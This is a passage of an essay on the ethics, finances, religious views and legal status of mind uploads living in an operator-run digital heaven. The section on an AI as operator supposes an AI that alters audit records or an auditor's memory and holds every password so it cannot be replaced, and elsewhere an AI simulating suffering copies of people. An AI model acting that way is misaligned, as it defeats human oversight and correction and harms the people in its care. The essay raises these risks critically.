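Technicians with access to Ana's memory could repair gaps left by a poor scan, but they could also destroy evidence. If she were the town's only witness to a neighbour's disappearance, they could delete her memory of it. In *Upload*, a chapter about the television series of that name, Bhargava points out that staff at Horizen, the company behind the show's virtual resort, can view, corrupt or delete a resident's memory files at the click of a button.

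The operator also supplies every sensation. It can keep Ana's knee from hurting, and it could bring the pain back if she complained about the company. A more ordinary abuse would be to make the free food tasteless. Nathan, the hero of *Upload*, can take drinks from his fridge but has to pay extra for the coffee he wants.

Every message between Ana and her sister passes through the operator's machines. The operator could block fraudsters, but it could also listen in, or block Ana's complaints and send her sister cheerful replies written by a chatbot. According to *The Ethics of a Digital Afterlife*, an article in the Australian church magazine *Insights*, the government in the series lets the company relax its privacy measures after opponents attack the resort. Staff can then read residents' thoughts to find dissidents. Anyone can watch the residents' dreams on video channels, and the company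 owns whatever it finds.

Copying protects residents against hardware failure, but Bostrom and Shulman warn that exact copies would also let someone search for a mind's psychological weaknesses by experiment. Suppose Ana has to decide whether to renew her contract at a higher price. The operator could start 1,000 copies of her, try a different sales pitch on each, delete them all, and use the most successful pitch on Ana. If the operator could edit her desires, it wouldn't need a pitch, because the technique that freed her from a craving for cigarettes could also make her stop wanting to leave.

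An operator could pause residents to replace a failed server without harming anyone, but could also pause protesters until the vote they were protesting was over. Deletion would let a tired resident die when she chose, provided the operator also deleted her backups. Vanderbeke notes that an upload who shuts herself down may have a backup that someone can restart. An operator could abuse the power to delete by deleting residents who want to live or by refusing to delete those who want to die.

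### Who pays, and what happens when the money runs out

Someone has to pay to run an upload for as long as she lives. One method is an endowment, E, which covers the annual cost, C, from investments that earn a return of r after inflation:

E = C / r

If Ana costs $1,000 a year to run and her investments earn 2%, she needs a fund of $50,000. If the return drops to 1%, the fund brings in only $500 a year. She could then live at about half speed indefinitely, or at full speed for about 70 years before the money ran out.

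The uploads in *Permutation City*, called Copies, pay for computing by the hour and hope to live on investments and trust funds. Early in the novel, Copies run seventeen times slower than life, so an afternoon with a great-grandfather takes up half a week. Metavert's *Permutation City*, a short web page on the novel, adds that wealthy Copies run fast in rich surroundings while poor ones run slowly in degraded simulations. Any real operator that charged for computing would produce a similar gap between rich and poor, because running an upload faster costs more.

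Copies also have to compete with other users for computing power. At times a weather-control project meant to prevent droughts buys all that is available, and the Copies stop until it has finished. Pausing them to save living people seems defensible if the Copies lose only time. But one character expects the competition to end with governments outlawing Copies and confiscating their trusts, and an endowment would not protect them from that.

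An uploaded person's subscription is usually paid for by someone else. In the television series *Upload*, Nathan's girlfriend, Ingrid, holds his account and threatens to delete it if he doesn't do as she wishes. "Now she literally owns me," he concludes. His mother takes him away on a hard disk to try providers she can afford, but none of them is as good. Residents with only two gigabytes of data a month, known as 2Gigs, freeze when it runs out, and even thinking uses it up. Marinotti and Lubin (2021), in *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction*, point out that the customer is the living person, who is buying a simulation of a loved one, and that the upload is the service.

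Ana's community would be in Ingrid's position. If it threatened to stop paying when Ana missed a service, she might spend centuries practising a religion she no longer believed in.

She might prefer to earn her own living, which Horizen forbids its residents to do. But if the operator were also her employer, it would control both her wages and her costs. If she earned $1,200 a year and paid $1,000 for computing, the operator could raise the charge to $1,300, and she would fall $100 further into debt every year. She would have to use the operator's network to look for a better job.

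If the operator went bankrupt, the residents' lives would depend on what happened to its assets. If a town of one million residents cost $1 billion a year to run, a liquidator who took three months to find a buyer would have to raise nearly $250 million to keep it running. Pausing the whole town would be much cheaper, and mostly harmless if someone restarted it soon. However, Bostrom and Shulman note that hardware occupied by one digital mind may be cheap to reuse for copies of others, so the creditors might get more for empty servers than for occupied ones. A buyer might also want the residents in order to exploit them, for example by making thousands of copies of the best accountant.

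Ana's community could reduce the danger by keeping her endowment in a trust outside the company, with enough money to store her file and move it elsewhere. The trust would also have to keep the file usable. Vanderbeke quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil's sensible advice to make frequent backups and keep converting them to current formats, but a paused upload would have to rely on someone else to do this.

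### Contentment made to order

The operator of a digital heaven could get every resident to praise it without threatening anyone. It could edit residents' desires after they arrived, or start several slightly different versions of each person and keep the one who liked the place best. Suppose a visitor thinks there is a 50% chance that the place is well run. If 80% of unedited residents would approve of a well-run place and 20% of a badly run one, hearing that a randomly chosen resident approves should raise the visitor's estimate to 80%. If the operator has edited every resident to approve however the place is run, that resident's approval should leave the estimate at 50%.

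Bostrom and Shulman treat consent as necessary but not sufficient. They think nobody should make an AI work without its informed consent if it is able to consent, and that designers should aim for minds that are likely to approve of having been created. But they would also avoid creating a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve, because its makers could have engineered the approval. For example, an edit could make Ana proud to suffer for the company even if she were in pain most days.

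It is harder to say what is wrong if the edited residents really are happy. If well-being consists only of pleasure, an edited Ana may be doing very well, even though her saying so is poor evidence of it. If it also matters that she lives by values she arrived at herself, she has lost something, though she can't feel the loss.

People already change their desires on purpose, often for good reasons. A smoker may take a drug to reduce cravings, and someone with depression may take one to regain interest in things. Bostrom and Shulman count freedom from addiction and a greater capacity to enjoy life among the possible benefits of editing minds. In *Permutation City*, a character called Peer dies in a climbing accident and wakes in the virtual slums, according to the study guide SuperSummary. He adopts a philosophy of defining his own reality without deference to the outside world, and an essay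 in Reactor describes him as persistently rewriting who he is. If a town banned all editing, Ana could not use software to make the kind of change she could once have made with medicine.

Even a free choice can go wrong and be hard to undo. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people may fail to foresee the drawbacks of new motives, which then make them unwilling to change back. If Ana edited out her religious doubts, she would not want them back. She might also make the edit under pressure. Bostrom and Shulman list religious authorities, employers and family among the possible sources of such pressure.

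One proposed safeguard is to let an earlier saved version of a person observe the effects of an edit and then approve or veto it. For example, Ana could save a copy of herself on Monday, make the edit, and let the copy watch her for a month. A veto would be hard on the edited Ana, who would lose the month she had lived since the edit. The procedure would also be worthless if the operator had tampered with the copy. But it has an advantage over an ordinary cooling-off period, because the unedited Ana would judge the edit instead of the edited one.

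### An AI as operator

An AI could run a digital heaven in place of human staff, who would be much too slow for some residents. For an upload living at 1,000 times human speed, an hour-long emergency would be over in 3.6 seconds, when a technician might still be reading the alert. An AI could respond at the resident's own speed while watching over a million others. It would have no relatives to favour, and copies of it could apply the same rules throughout.

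An impartial AI might also uphold an agreement for longer than any human government could. Bostrom and Shulman describe "treaty bots", AIs built to enforce an agreement that the parties can't easily break. By copying such minds exactly, people could make a constitution extremely stable. The same method would preserve a tyranny as effectively as the rights of a minority, so the value of an impartial AI would depend on the rules it enforced.

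The founders would first have to understand the AI they were installing. Bostrom and Shulman say that even if an AI is trustworthy, humans would find this difficult to verify, especially if the AI can think strategically. If Ana's community and the company built one together so that both could understand it, the company's engineers could still hide a flaw that the community's only programmer would miss. The community could instead build the AI itself and let the company inspect it, but only if the community had the skill to build a good enough one.

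Residents would find it even harder to audit the AI. An auditor living in the town would read the AI's records on the AI's own machines, and the AI could alter the records or her memory of them. If it also controlled every password, nobody could replace it without its cooperation. A bad rule might then become practically impossible to change for a very long time, a state known as lock-in.

Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many permanent choices early, especially choices that might remove people's desire to reverse them. For Ana's town, that is a good reason to let an AI handle daily care but leave the power to dismiss it with people whose minds it doesn't run.

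### Punishment without a body

Prisoners age and die, and the state has to pay for every year they serve. In *Enhanced punishment*, Roache considers how technology might remove these limits. She wrote the post after a British court gave two people life sentences, with a minimum of thirty years, for murdering a four-year-old boy they had starved and beaten. She calculates that an upload running a million times faster than a brain could serve a 1,000-year sentence in eight and a half hours. A few more hours would provide several centuries of rehabilitation. Roache later added a note that she doesn't advocate such punishments. She also doubted that anyone would ever establish with enough confidence that the upload was the criminal.

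One reader replied that Britain already has access to whips and racks but doesn't use them, because people think it wrong for the state to inflict such suffering on anyone. A faster computer doesn't change that. Roache answered that there may be room for punishments more severe than today's that still fall short of torture. That may be so, but 1,000 years in a cell is very unlikely to be one of them. The punishment would also be over before a judge could hear an appeal. If it began at eleven at night, it would end by half past seven the next morning.

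In the *Black Mirror* episode "White Christmas", an officer leaving for his Christmas holiday sets an uploaded murderer's experience to 1,000 years a minute, or 1.44 million years for each day he is away. That is over 500 times Roache's speed, which is already around the upper end of what Shulman and Bostrom think possible. Even at only 1,000 times human speed, an operator could make a weekend last about five and a half years.

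An operator with backups of a prisoner could reset him to his first day every morning, so that he never got used to the cell or came any closer to release. It could also put 100 copies of him through the same sentence. If Bostrom is right that identical experiences count separately, that would cause 100 times as much suffering for one crime. In *Permutation City*, a guilty banker called Thomas sends a cloned self to hell. The clone may feel just as guilty, but Thomas is still punishing someone else for what he did.

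### Suffering in private simulations

An operator could also cause suffering while trying to be kind. Suppose Ana's sister dies, and the AI that runs the town wants the gentlest way to tell her. It could try fifty wordings on fifty detailed copies of Ana to see how they react. Each copy would grieve, and the AI would delete them all before telling Ana herself. LessWrong describes a similar case, in which an AI simulates people in enough detail to make them conscious, lets them suffer through whatever it wants to test, then discards them.

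Bostrom calls this "mind crime". The EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* defines it as the mistreatment of morally relevant computational processes, and lists it among the ways he thinks a superintelligence project could end in catastrophe. Mind crime could occur entirely within the AI's own computer. A writer named Rourke, whose work Ethics Unwrapped discusses, extends the term to the abuse and exploitation of uploads.

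An AI could often avoid the problem by using a cruder model. Ana's sister, for example, could have predicted how Ana would take bad news without creating anyone. But a more detailed model may predict better, so an AI under pressure to be accurate would have a reason to build one that is closer to being a person. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that regulators may need to monitor an AI's internal computations, which would require a way to inspect private computers.

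They apply the same reasoning to entertainment. A contented digital actor may play a grieving widow, as human actors do. But if the actor prepared by creating a detailed inner character who really grieved, the performance would harm that character, unseen by the audience.

### Who would own a stored scan

Courts have not yet had to decide who owns a brain scan that someone could run. Ana's main protection would probably be the contract she signed while alive, probably a contract of adhesion, which is a standard form that the customer can only take or leave. Marinotti and Lubin explain that under California law, unequal bargaining power doesn't make such a contract unenforceable unless its terms are also overly harsh or one-sided. Nathan accepts Horizen's terms while dying on a hospital gurney, but Marinotti and Lubin think courts in his world would ignore the harshness of the terms because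 those courts don't regard uploads as legal persons.

That may be too pessimistic in Ana's case, because a judge could ask whether the terms were harsh to the living woman who signed them. But someone else would have to sue after her death, and her community might be reluctant to do so if the same contract gave it control of her account. Live Science reports that Anders Sandberg also asks whether a contract would apply to both copies if someone copied one of the parties.

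Laws on dead people's data are patchy. France has created a system for handling it, while England overlooks the issue entirely, according to SCL's *Emerging Technologies, Personality Laws and the Dead*. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that inconsistent national laws have left companies such as Google and Facebook to write their own policies on dead users' accounts. *Who Owns Our Digital Afterlife?*, a sponsored article in The Chronicle of Higher Education, says that emails, avatars and other digital remains often have no clear owner and fall under platform contracts instead of inheritance law. If courts treated Ana's scan the same way, the operator's terms might override a will leaving it to her sister.

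Copyright fits a scan of Ana's brain badly, because it protects creative works and nobody composed her brain. The operator could own the software that runs her without owning her. Marinotti and Lubin report that the US Copyright Office registers only works created by human beings, so it might refuse to register the memoirs she wrote in the town. In 2020 a court in Shenzhen, China, protected stories written by an AI called Dreamwriter, but it gave the rights to Tencent, the company that had made the AI. If a court treated Ana's upload like Dreamwriter, the operator would own her memoirs.

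Some American states protect the likenesses of the dead. *A Right to Be Left Dead* describes a 2020 New York law that covers computer-generated performances, but only for people who regularly acted, sang, danced or played an instrument. A 2022 Louisiana law lets people block unauthorised commercial use of a person's identity, including digital replicas, for fifty years after death. These laws might stop an operator from using Ana's face in an advertisement, but they are poorly suited to a case where an operator secretly runs her scan and hurts her.

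Theft would expose the same gap. Gizmodo mentions the possibility of bootleg copies of digital minds, and Bostrom and Shulman think software piracy could then amount to kidnapping. Under current law, a prosecutor would probably have to treat the theft of Ana's file as a computer crime.

Sandberg proposes that uploads should own the hardware they run on, or at least have legal protection for it, because it is in a sense their body. He adds that encryption might help. Chomanski objects that imperfect people would have to enforce those protections too, and might put their own interests first. His objection is fair, but it applies to every law that protects the weak. Ownership would at least give Ana's upload a claim against a liquidator who wanted to sell her server.

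## What religious traditions say about uploads

Ana's religious community pays the operator, so its leaders would have to decide whether their faith allows uploading. They might ask whether her soul could accompany the upload, whether an upload could be Ana without her body, whether people may build an afterlife, and whether anyone should want to stay in one forever. Believers disagree about these questions within religions as well as between them. No scripture mentions uploading, so they have to reason from older teachings about souls, bodies and death.

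### Whether a soul could accompany the upload

The International Theological Commission, a panel of Catholic theologians that advises the Vatican, describes the soul in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026) as what "unifies and organises matter into a living body". On this Catholic view, the soul isn't a separate thing located among a person's synapses, so technicians couldn't move it to a computer by copying the synapses.

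The Commission also holds that a new personal being can appear in the material world only through a direct act of God. An upload could therefore have a soul only if God gave it one, but a priest can't tell from this teaching whether God would. A Catholic could conclude either that the upload is a soulless machine or that God has given a soul to a new person, who has Ana's memories but isn't Ana.

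*Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican note on AI (2025), objects to using "intelligence" in the same sense for people and machines. It holds that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, whereas engineers define a machine's intelligence by what it does and often presume that a machine can replicate the mind's activities in digitised steps. This criticism fits chatbots better than uploads, because an emulation would copy a whole brain rather than just perform a set of tasks. It would also apply to uploads if thinking requires a living body, which functionalists deny.

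The *Bhagavad Gita*, a central Hindu scripture, compares the self changing bodies to a person replacing worn-out clothes. Many Hindu schools distinguish the self from the memories and habits that a scan would copy, and hold that a person's past actions determine the next body. On this view, a computer running Ana's scan would not necessarily be her self's next body. Her self might even have begun another life while her brain was in storage, in which case the upload would have her memories but not her self.

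Buddhists generally deny that there is a permanent self to move. In *The Questions of King Milinda*, an ancient dialogue, a monk compares rebirth to lighting one lamp from another. The new flame depends on the old one, but nothing travels across. This seems close to Parfit's view of survival, and a Buddhist might infer that an upload could continue Ana as well as anything could. But Buddhists usually think that what continues is a stream of consciousness shaped by past actions, and a copied brain might not carry it. In *Gentle Bridges* (1992), a book of conversations with scientists, the Dalai Lama would not rule out that such a stream could enter a computer, given the right physical conditions and karma. He was talking about computers in general rather than uploads, and other Buddhist teachers may disagree with him.

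According to the Qur'an, the spirit is God's affair, and people have only a little knowledge of it. A Muslim scholar could take this as an equally good reason not to declare that an upload has a soul or that it lacks one.

### Whether the body is part of the person

The International Theological Commission writes that "corporeality is essential to the identity of the person". It expects God to save the whole person through bodily resurrection. It also accuses transhumanists, who want to overcome human limits with technology, of what Pope Francis called neo-Gnosticism, the hope of being saved from the body, the community and history. Mladin objects to uploading on similar grounds. He describes its aim as living indefinitely as a disembodied mind, and calls the idea scientifically and philosophically incoherent.

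Steinhart (2012), in *Digital Theology*, replies that the charge of Gnosticism makes little sense because the best-known believers in uploading are materialists who think a disembodied mind is impossible. They compare the mind to the shape of a ball. Another ball could have the same shape, but the shape can't exist without something that has it. They hate illness and ageing, and want bodies free of both.

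Steinhart is right about the doctrine. Ana's upload would have a simulated body and run on real hardware, so "disembodied" is the wrong word. But the Commission's better objection is that the simulated body isn't hers. The Commission sees the body each person receives as a gift, weaknesses included, and suggests that even a disability can be an inescapable part of who someone is.

That objection is hard to apply consistently. The Commission welcomes medicine, so it would presumably accept surgery to repair Ana's knee. It asks that human enhancement balance what is "technically possible" with what is "humanly sensible", but people who agree with that could still disagree about a new knee, an artificial heart or a chip that replaces part of the brain.

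Steinhart notes that the Christian writers John Hick, Bruce Reichenbach and Donald MacKay all used computer analogies to explain resurrection, which makes uploading look less strange. Hick, a Protestant theologian, suggested that God could create a replica of a dead person in another world, provided information passed from the old person to the new one in a lawful way. If that replica would be the same person, an upload can't be disqualified just for being a replica. Someone who accepts Hick's theory has to object to something else, such as the quality of the copy or the presumption of the people who made it.

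Muslims and Jews have also traditionally expected a bodily resurrection. The Qur'an promises that God will reassemble people's bones, down to their fingertips. The medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides listed resurrection among the principles of his faith, but he also described the final world to come as one without bodies, and other rabbis criticised him for it. Jews who agree with Maimonides have less reason than his critics to think a person's final state must be bodily, though this doesn't make software a suitable alternative.

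The scan itself poses a more immediate problem under Jewish and Islamic law, which generally require prompt burial and restrict cutting up the dead. Ana's technicians would store her brain for years before slicing it into sections thinner than a hair. Rabbis commonly allow exceptions to save a life, but whether one could cover a scan would depend on whether the upload is Ana, since otherwise uploading would not save her.

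### A rival to God's afterlife

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on protecting the human person in the age of AI. At its launch, Cardinal Fernandez (2026), who heads the Vatican's doctrine office, quoted its statement that humanity "must not be replaced or surpassed". He also said that some forms of transhumanism invite people to anticipate a life in paradise.

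The Commission accepts the wish to become more than we are as part of human nature, but thinks only God can fulfil it, by letting people share in the divine life. It contrasts this gift with the serpent's offer in Genesis, that people could make themselves like gods. By this reasoning, a town full of uploads would be wrong mainly because of what its builders claimed for it.

*On the Magnificence of Humanity*, a Christian transhumanist's response to the encyclical, is friendlier than one might expect. It praises the pope's pastoral approach and takes from the encyclical the question of what these technologies will do for "the least among us". By that standard, a town that admitted the poor might be easier to defend than one that sold eternal life to the rich.

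Members of the Mormon Transhumanist Association go further, affirming that science and technology are among the means God has ordained for human exaltation, including immortality and resurrection. On this view, engineers who built a good virtual world would be helping God, much as a doctor might. The association doesn't speak for the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and other members of that church could object that they expect to rise with bodies of flesh and bone.

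The comparison with medicine seems right up to a point. Few believers treat hospitals as rivals to heaven because they postpone death, and uploading would also only postpone it, since every server eventually fails. A believer could move into the town as she might move to a healthier climate, and still expect to meet God after she dies. The town becomes a rival to heaven when its operator tells residents that there is no afterlife or that they no longer need one.

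The Commission insists that history can't be complete without justice for its victims, including those whose suffering nobody recorded. No operator of a digital heaven could provide that justice, because it could admit only people whose brains had been preserved. It could do nothing for a child who died in a famine in 1300, whom Christians believe God can help.

### Steinhart's digital theology

The philosopher Eric Steinhart uses the name "digital theology" for religious ideas he finds mainly in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec, the physicist Frank Tipler and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He thinks digital theology borrows a lot from Christianity but shouldn't be dismissed as a heresy, because it is a separate system that could compete with other religions. Most groups that discuss its themes don't claim to be religious, but he names three that do: the Terasem Movement, the Society for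 Universal Immortalism and the Mormon Transhumanist Association.

Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs. The first four are physics and chemistry, biology, brains, and technology. In the fifth, people merge with their machines, and in the sixth, the whole universe becomes conscious and thinks. This history leads towards the Omega Point, which Tipler describes as an infinitely powerful computer and Kurzweil as a limit that the universe approaches but never reaches. Both regard it as divine, though neither believes in anything supernatural.

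If our universe is a simulation, the machine that runs it is also a possible creator. Steinhart calls this machine the Great Computer. It would seem all-knowing and all-powerful to us, but it would be just another physical object. Its operators might also be simulated. Steinhart reports Bostrom's argument that this possibility could give everyone a reason to behave well, since operators who hope for kindness from those simulating them should be kind to those they simulate.

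Digital theologians hope for four kinds of immortality. The table gives Steinhart's main criticism of each.

| Kind | How it would work | Steinhart's criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Mind uploading | Technicians transfer a mind from its natural body to an artificial one | It is uncertain whether the transfer would work, and whether the same person would result |
| Archaeological resurrection | A future computer rebuilds the dead from traces they left behind | The traces are far too poor |
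| Brute-force resurrection | A future computer runs every possible human being | Nothing passes from the dead person to the new one |
| Promotion | Whoever runs our universe copies us into their own | We may not be simulated, and they may not care about us |

Archaeological resurrection is the kind that would help the child from 1300. Steinhart thinks it fails because the fine structure of a brain decays within minutes of death and most people leave hardly any records. He mentions a simulation of an ancient Puebloan community in Arizona from roughly 800 to 1300. Archaeologists could model households as they appeared, moved and vanished, but didn't try to model individuals because they had no data on them.

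Tipler concedes the point about lost information, but argues that a big enough computer could work through every possible human genome and every way each body might develop, and so would eventually produce someone exactly like the child. It would also produce someone exactly like Sherlock Holmes. Tipler thinks survival requires only exact similarity. Steinhart answers that the new person would have existed even if the child had never lived, so nobody has been resurrected. That seems correct, since the computer would also produce countless children with slightly different pasts, and nothing about the real child's life would have caused any of them to exist.

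Steinhart is more favorable to promotion, which he calls intriguing despite its considerable uncertainty. He thinks the arguments that we are simulated are about as good as two familiar arguments for God. But he notes that all four hopes require great optimism, because order and concern for human life would have to keep increasing. Someone who believes in a loving God can explain that increase, but an atheist needs another explanation. This problem affects uploading least, because Ana would depend only on a competent, paid operator rather than on a benevolent universe.

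### Whether endless life would be good

Digital theologians mostly assume that people should want to live forever in better and better bodies. The Commission thinks this misunderstands eternal life, and describes one response to our limits as an escape into "a fictitious infinity". It understands eternal life as sharing in God's own life. This can begin before death, and a million pleasant years by the harbour wouldn't by themselves bring Ana any closer to it.

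It also raises concerns about the people outside, because a society that pursued immortality might lose interest in having children and might divide into an immortal elite and others whom the elite regarded as primitive. Neither outcome is inevitable, since a town could admit everyone and its residents could still care about their grandchildren. But when hardware is scarce, each resident who never leaves takes a place that someone else could have used.

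Buddhists have a different objection, which is that a digital heaven would not free anyone from the cycle of rebirth. The Buddha's first sermon includes the craving for continued existence among the causes of suffering. Traditional Buddhist teaching also includes heavens, whose inhabitants enjoy enormously long lives before they die and are reborn elsewhere, sometimes somewhere worse. A digital heaven could be delightful for ages, as these are, but its comforts might make residents less inclined to seek freedom. Many Hindus could object similarly, because they also hope to be released from the cycle.

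Extra time might still be useful. Pure Land Buddhists hope to be reborn in a realm where enlightenment is easier to reach, and someone might defend a virtual monastery on similar grounds. Most of these objections are to treating the town as the final goal of life. They are weaker against a long stay that a resident can end and uses for something other than comfort.

### What surveys of ordinary people have found

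Official doctrine poorly predicts what individual believers would think of a neighbour who uploaded. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) asked 1,007 native English speakers, recruited through the website Prolific, to judge a fictional scientist who injects himself with tiny robots. The robots replace his neurons one by one and copy his brain's functions to a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer.

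Participants responded to nine statements, such as "The scientist acted in a morally correct way", on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers averaged the answers into an approval score. They also asked participants what they thought happens after death, and measured how strongly participants felt their own lives mattered in the grand scheme of things.

| Belief about an afterlife | Participants | Average approval | Change in approval for each extra point of mattering |
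|---|---|---|---|
| There is none | 298 | 4.58 | −0.18 |
| Uncertain | 369 | 4.21 | −0.28 |
| There is one | 340 | 3.91 | −0.20 |

Believers in an afterlife approved less than non-believers, but only by about two thirds of a point. Their average was just below the middle of the scale, so as a group they were lukewarm. A stronger sense of mattering also went with lower approval, but the correlation was only −0.19, which accounts for under 4% of the variation in answers. Feeling that life has a purpose, or makes sense, was even more weakly related to approval, and these links disappeared once the researchers took mattering into account.

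Laakasuo and colleagues emphasise that mattering had the steepest effect among people who were uncertain about an afterlife, but the evidence is thin because the margins of error for the three groups overlap heavily. They call the whole analysis exploratory because they hadn't registered it in advance.

Believers who expect to go to heaven may have no use for an upload, but that doesn't explain why they would disapprove of other people uploading themselves. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that religious participants may have seen the scientist's act as suicide, or as taking a decision that belongs to God. The Commission expresses the second idea in its statement that only God "can decide who is born and who dies."

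The team's earlier studies found other influences. In a 2018 study, people who feared death or were familiar with science fiction approved of uploading more, while people who were easily disgusted by sexual matters or cared a lot about moral purity approved less. Religious people approved less in an American sample but not in a Finnish one, so the effect of religion may depend on the society. A 2021 study linked approval to Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends. The effects of disgust and science fiction in the 2018 study remained after it controlled for attitudes to suicide. Nobody ran the same check on the later finding about the afterlife.

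These results provide little information about particular religions. Only about a quarter of the 2023 sample were monotheists, and the researchers grouped together everyone who believed in any kind of survival, so a Catholic who expected resurrection counted the same as a Hindu who expected rebirth. A survey taken at one time also can't show that belief in an afterlife causes disapproval.

A further difficulty is that the scientist wakes up in the story, so participants are led to assume that the upload is conscious and that it is him. Many theologians would dispute both. The scientist also destroys his own body while he is alive, whereas Ana's technicians would scan her after she died. And judging a stranger in a story is much easier than deciding whether to pay for a sister's upload or pray beside it.

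### What each doctrine would demand

The widest prohibition would come from people who regard a destructive scan as killing. If scanning a healthy person is suicide, they have the same reason to forbid it to everyone as to forbid other suicides, and they would probably ask the state to do so. This argument doesn't apply to Ana, who was already dead. Someone who objects because the technicians cut up her body could demand that they bury it whole, but people usually apply that duty only to members of their own faith. Someone who thinks a virtual heaven is a false promise has grounds to warn people against it, and perhaps to stop the operator from advertising it as salvation.

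If leaders decide that the upload isn't Ana, they could allow it to run but deny it her place in the community. They would hold a funeral for Ana, and her husband would be free to marry again in church. A Catholic priest would have other reasons to refuse the upload communion. It couldn't consume the rite's bread and wine outside the simulation, and the Commission is already wary of virtual blessings.

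Jewish law offers a close precedent. In a story from the Talmud, a rabbi creates an artificial man who can't answer when another rabbi speaks to him, and the second rabbi returns him to dust. Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi (d. 1718) later asked whether such a being could count towards the ten people needed for communal prayer, and concluded that it could not. Ana's upload could answer and recite the prayers from memory, so a modern rabbi might distinguish the two cases.

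Refusing rites to an upload is much easier to justify than deleting it. Mladin describes a proposal by the ethicists Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi to treat the data people leave behind as an "informational corpse", under rules like those museums use for human remains. A community that saw an upload this way might want to lay it to rest by switching it off. But if the upload is a person, doing so would kill her. Catholics who accept the Commission's view of life and death would have to be especially careful, because the teaching that leads them to oppose creating uploads would also forbid deleting an upload who is a person, even at her own request.

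Believers who accept uploads would make demands too. A Christian transhumanist who asks about "the least among us" should want places for people who can't pay. A member of the Mormon Transhumanist Association could ask for rites that work in a virtual chapel. A Buddhist who accepts a long stay as a chance to practise has reason to want residents to be able to leave, and to oppose an operator who edits them until they no longer want to leave. A digital theologian who accepted Steinhart's criticisms of archaeological and brute-force resurrection would have reason to want everyone's brain preserved, since later computers couldn't be relied on to bring back people whose brains had been lost.

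The most demanding position is that the upload really is Ana and that God's law still binds her in the town. Her religious leaders would want a day of rest, a rule against copying residents, and limits on editing their minds. They would object, for example, that a technician who removed her doubts was interfering with her conscience. Because the operator decides what is possible in the town, they would need a contract requiring the operator to build these rules into the software, or a server of their own.

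## How disputes over the rules would arise

Ana's community would still be subject to other people's rules even if it had its own server. The machines would be in some country, whose courts might treat Ana's upload as a citizen or as a file. Her sister and the company running the machines might live under different laws. If the community started creating children or punishing sinners in the town, outsiders would want to intervene, and some would have the power to do so.

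### Citizen or software

Legal personhood is the ability to hold rights and duties in law, such as owning a house or suing a landlord. Companies have it, so it doesn't require consciousness. Several American states have nonetheless ruled it out for AI. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine legislatures that have passed or considered laws denying AI personhood, consciousness or moral status.

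| State | Latest recorded status | What it excludes | Would it cover an upload? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | "Artificial intelligence" and "inanimate objects" | Arguable |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | AI | Arguable |
| Utah | Law since 2024, with a court challenge pending in June 2026 | AI and ten other nonhuman categories | Arguable |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | AI, any "software program" and any machine | Very probably |
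| Oklahoma | Passed the House 94–2, but not enacted by the last recorded action in April 2026 | AI | Arguable |
| Ohio | In a House committee in April 2026 | Any software that simulates humanlike thinking | Very probably |
| Missouri, South Carolina, Washington | Bills pending in June 2026 | The same eleven categories as Utah | Arguable |

Tennessee's bill became Public Chapter 781 on 28 April, according to FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation. The law firm Orrick also lists it as law, though The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in June. LegiList's *HB 3546* shows no action on the Oklahoma bill after 21 April, and LegiList's *HB 469* shows the Ohio bill in committee since September 2025.

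The sponsors of state bills to deny AI personhood were mostly worried about things other than uploaded minds. According to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, Oklahoma's sponsor said AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and mentioned people trying to marry their AI companions. The title of Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) lists most of the reasons of that state's sponsors. Washington's bill, which also denies personhood to the weather, followed a local vote to give a river legal rights. Ohio's sponsor had a religious reason. When someone asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, he answered "imago dei", the doctrine that humans bear God's image.

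Courts would still have to apply the words the legislators chose. In Tennessee, "person" no longer includes "a software program", which on its face covers Ana's upload whether or not she is conscious. Her lawyer could argue that the legislators had chatbots in mind, or that Ana was a natural person and never stopped being one. The second argument would work only if the judge accepted that the upload is Ana. A state can't decide who counts as a person under the US Constitution, so a federal court might take a different view.

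The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would leave her lawyer with even fewer arguments. It defines AI as software "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" by computational methods, which could almost serve as a definition of an emulation. Under the bill, Ana's upload could not be legally recognised as anyone's wife or own property. Any assets associated with her would be assigned to whoever developed or ran her, so if Ana had left her savings to her upload, the operator might end up with them. The bill also declares AI systems "nonsentient" for all legal purposes, so a judge might have to disregard evidence that the upload was in pain.

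Idaho's law is easier to contest. *Idaho Legislation* denies personhood to "artificial intelligence" without defining the term, so a lawyer could argue that an intelligence copied from a human brain is not artificial. But the same sentence excludes inanimate objects, so the lawyer would also have to explain why a program on a server is not an inanimate object.

Suppose Canada made uploads citizens while Tennessee kept its law, and Ana's upload ran in Nashville. If the operator deleted her over an unpaid bill, the deletion would be the killing of a citizen under Canadian law but only the removal of a company's data under Tennessee law. A third country might classify her as a medical record, and its privacy rules could require the operator to delete her after a set number of years.

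Canada could hardly ignore this while its citizens were running on servers in Tennessee. It could freeze the operator's Canadian bank accounts or arrest its managers when they visited Toronto. Tennessee would have trouble ignoring Canada too, because Ana could send her file to a Canadian server overnight, and the operator would say the file was stolen property and want it back.

The United States had a similar dispute before the Civil War. Many people in Massachusetts regarded a man who had escaped from slavery in Virginia as free, while his enslaver still claimed him as property. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required officials in free states to help return him, which made many northerners angrier about slavery. This history suggests that letting each state decide for itself stops working once those whose status is disputed can cross the border. It doesn't show who would be right about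 uploads, since enslaved people were certainly persons and uploads may not be.

### One resident, several courts

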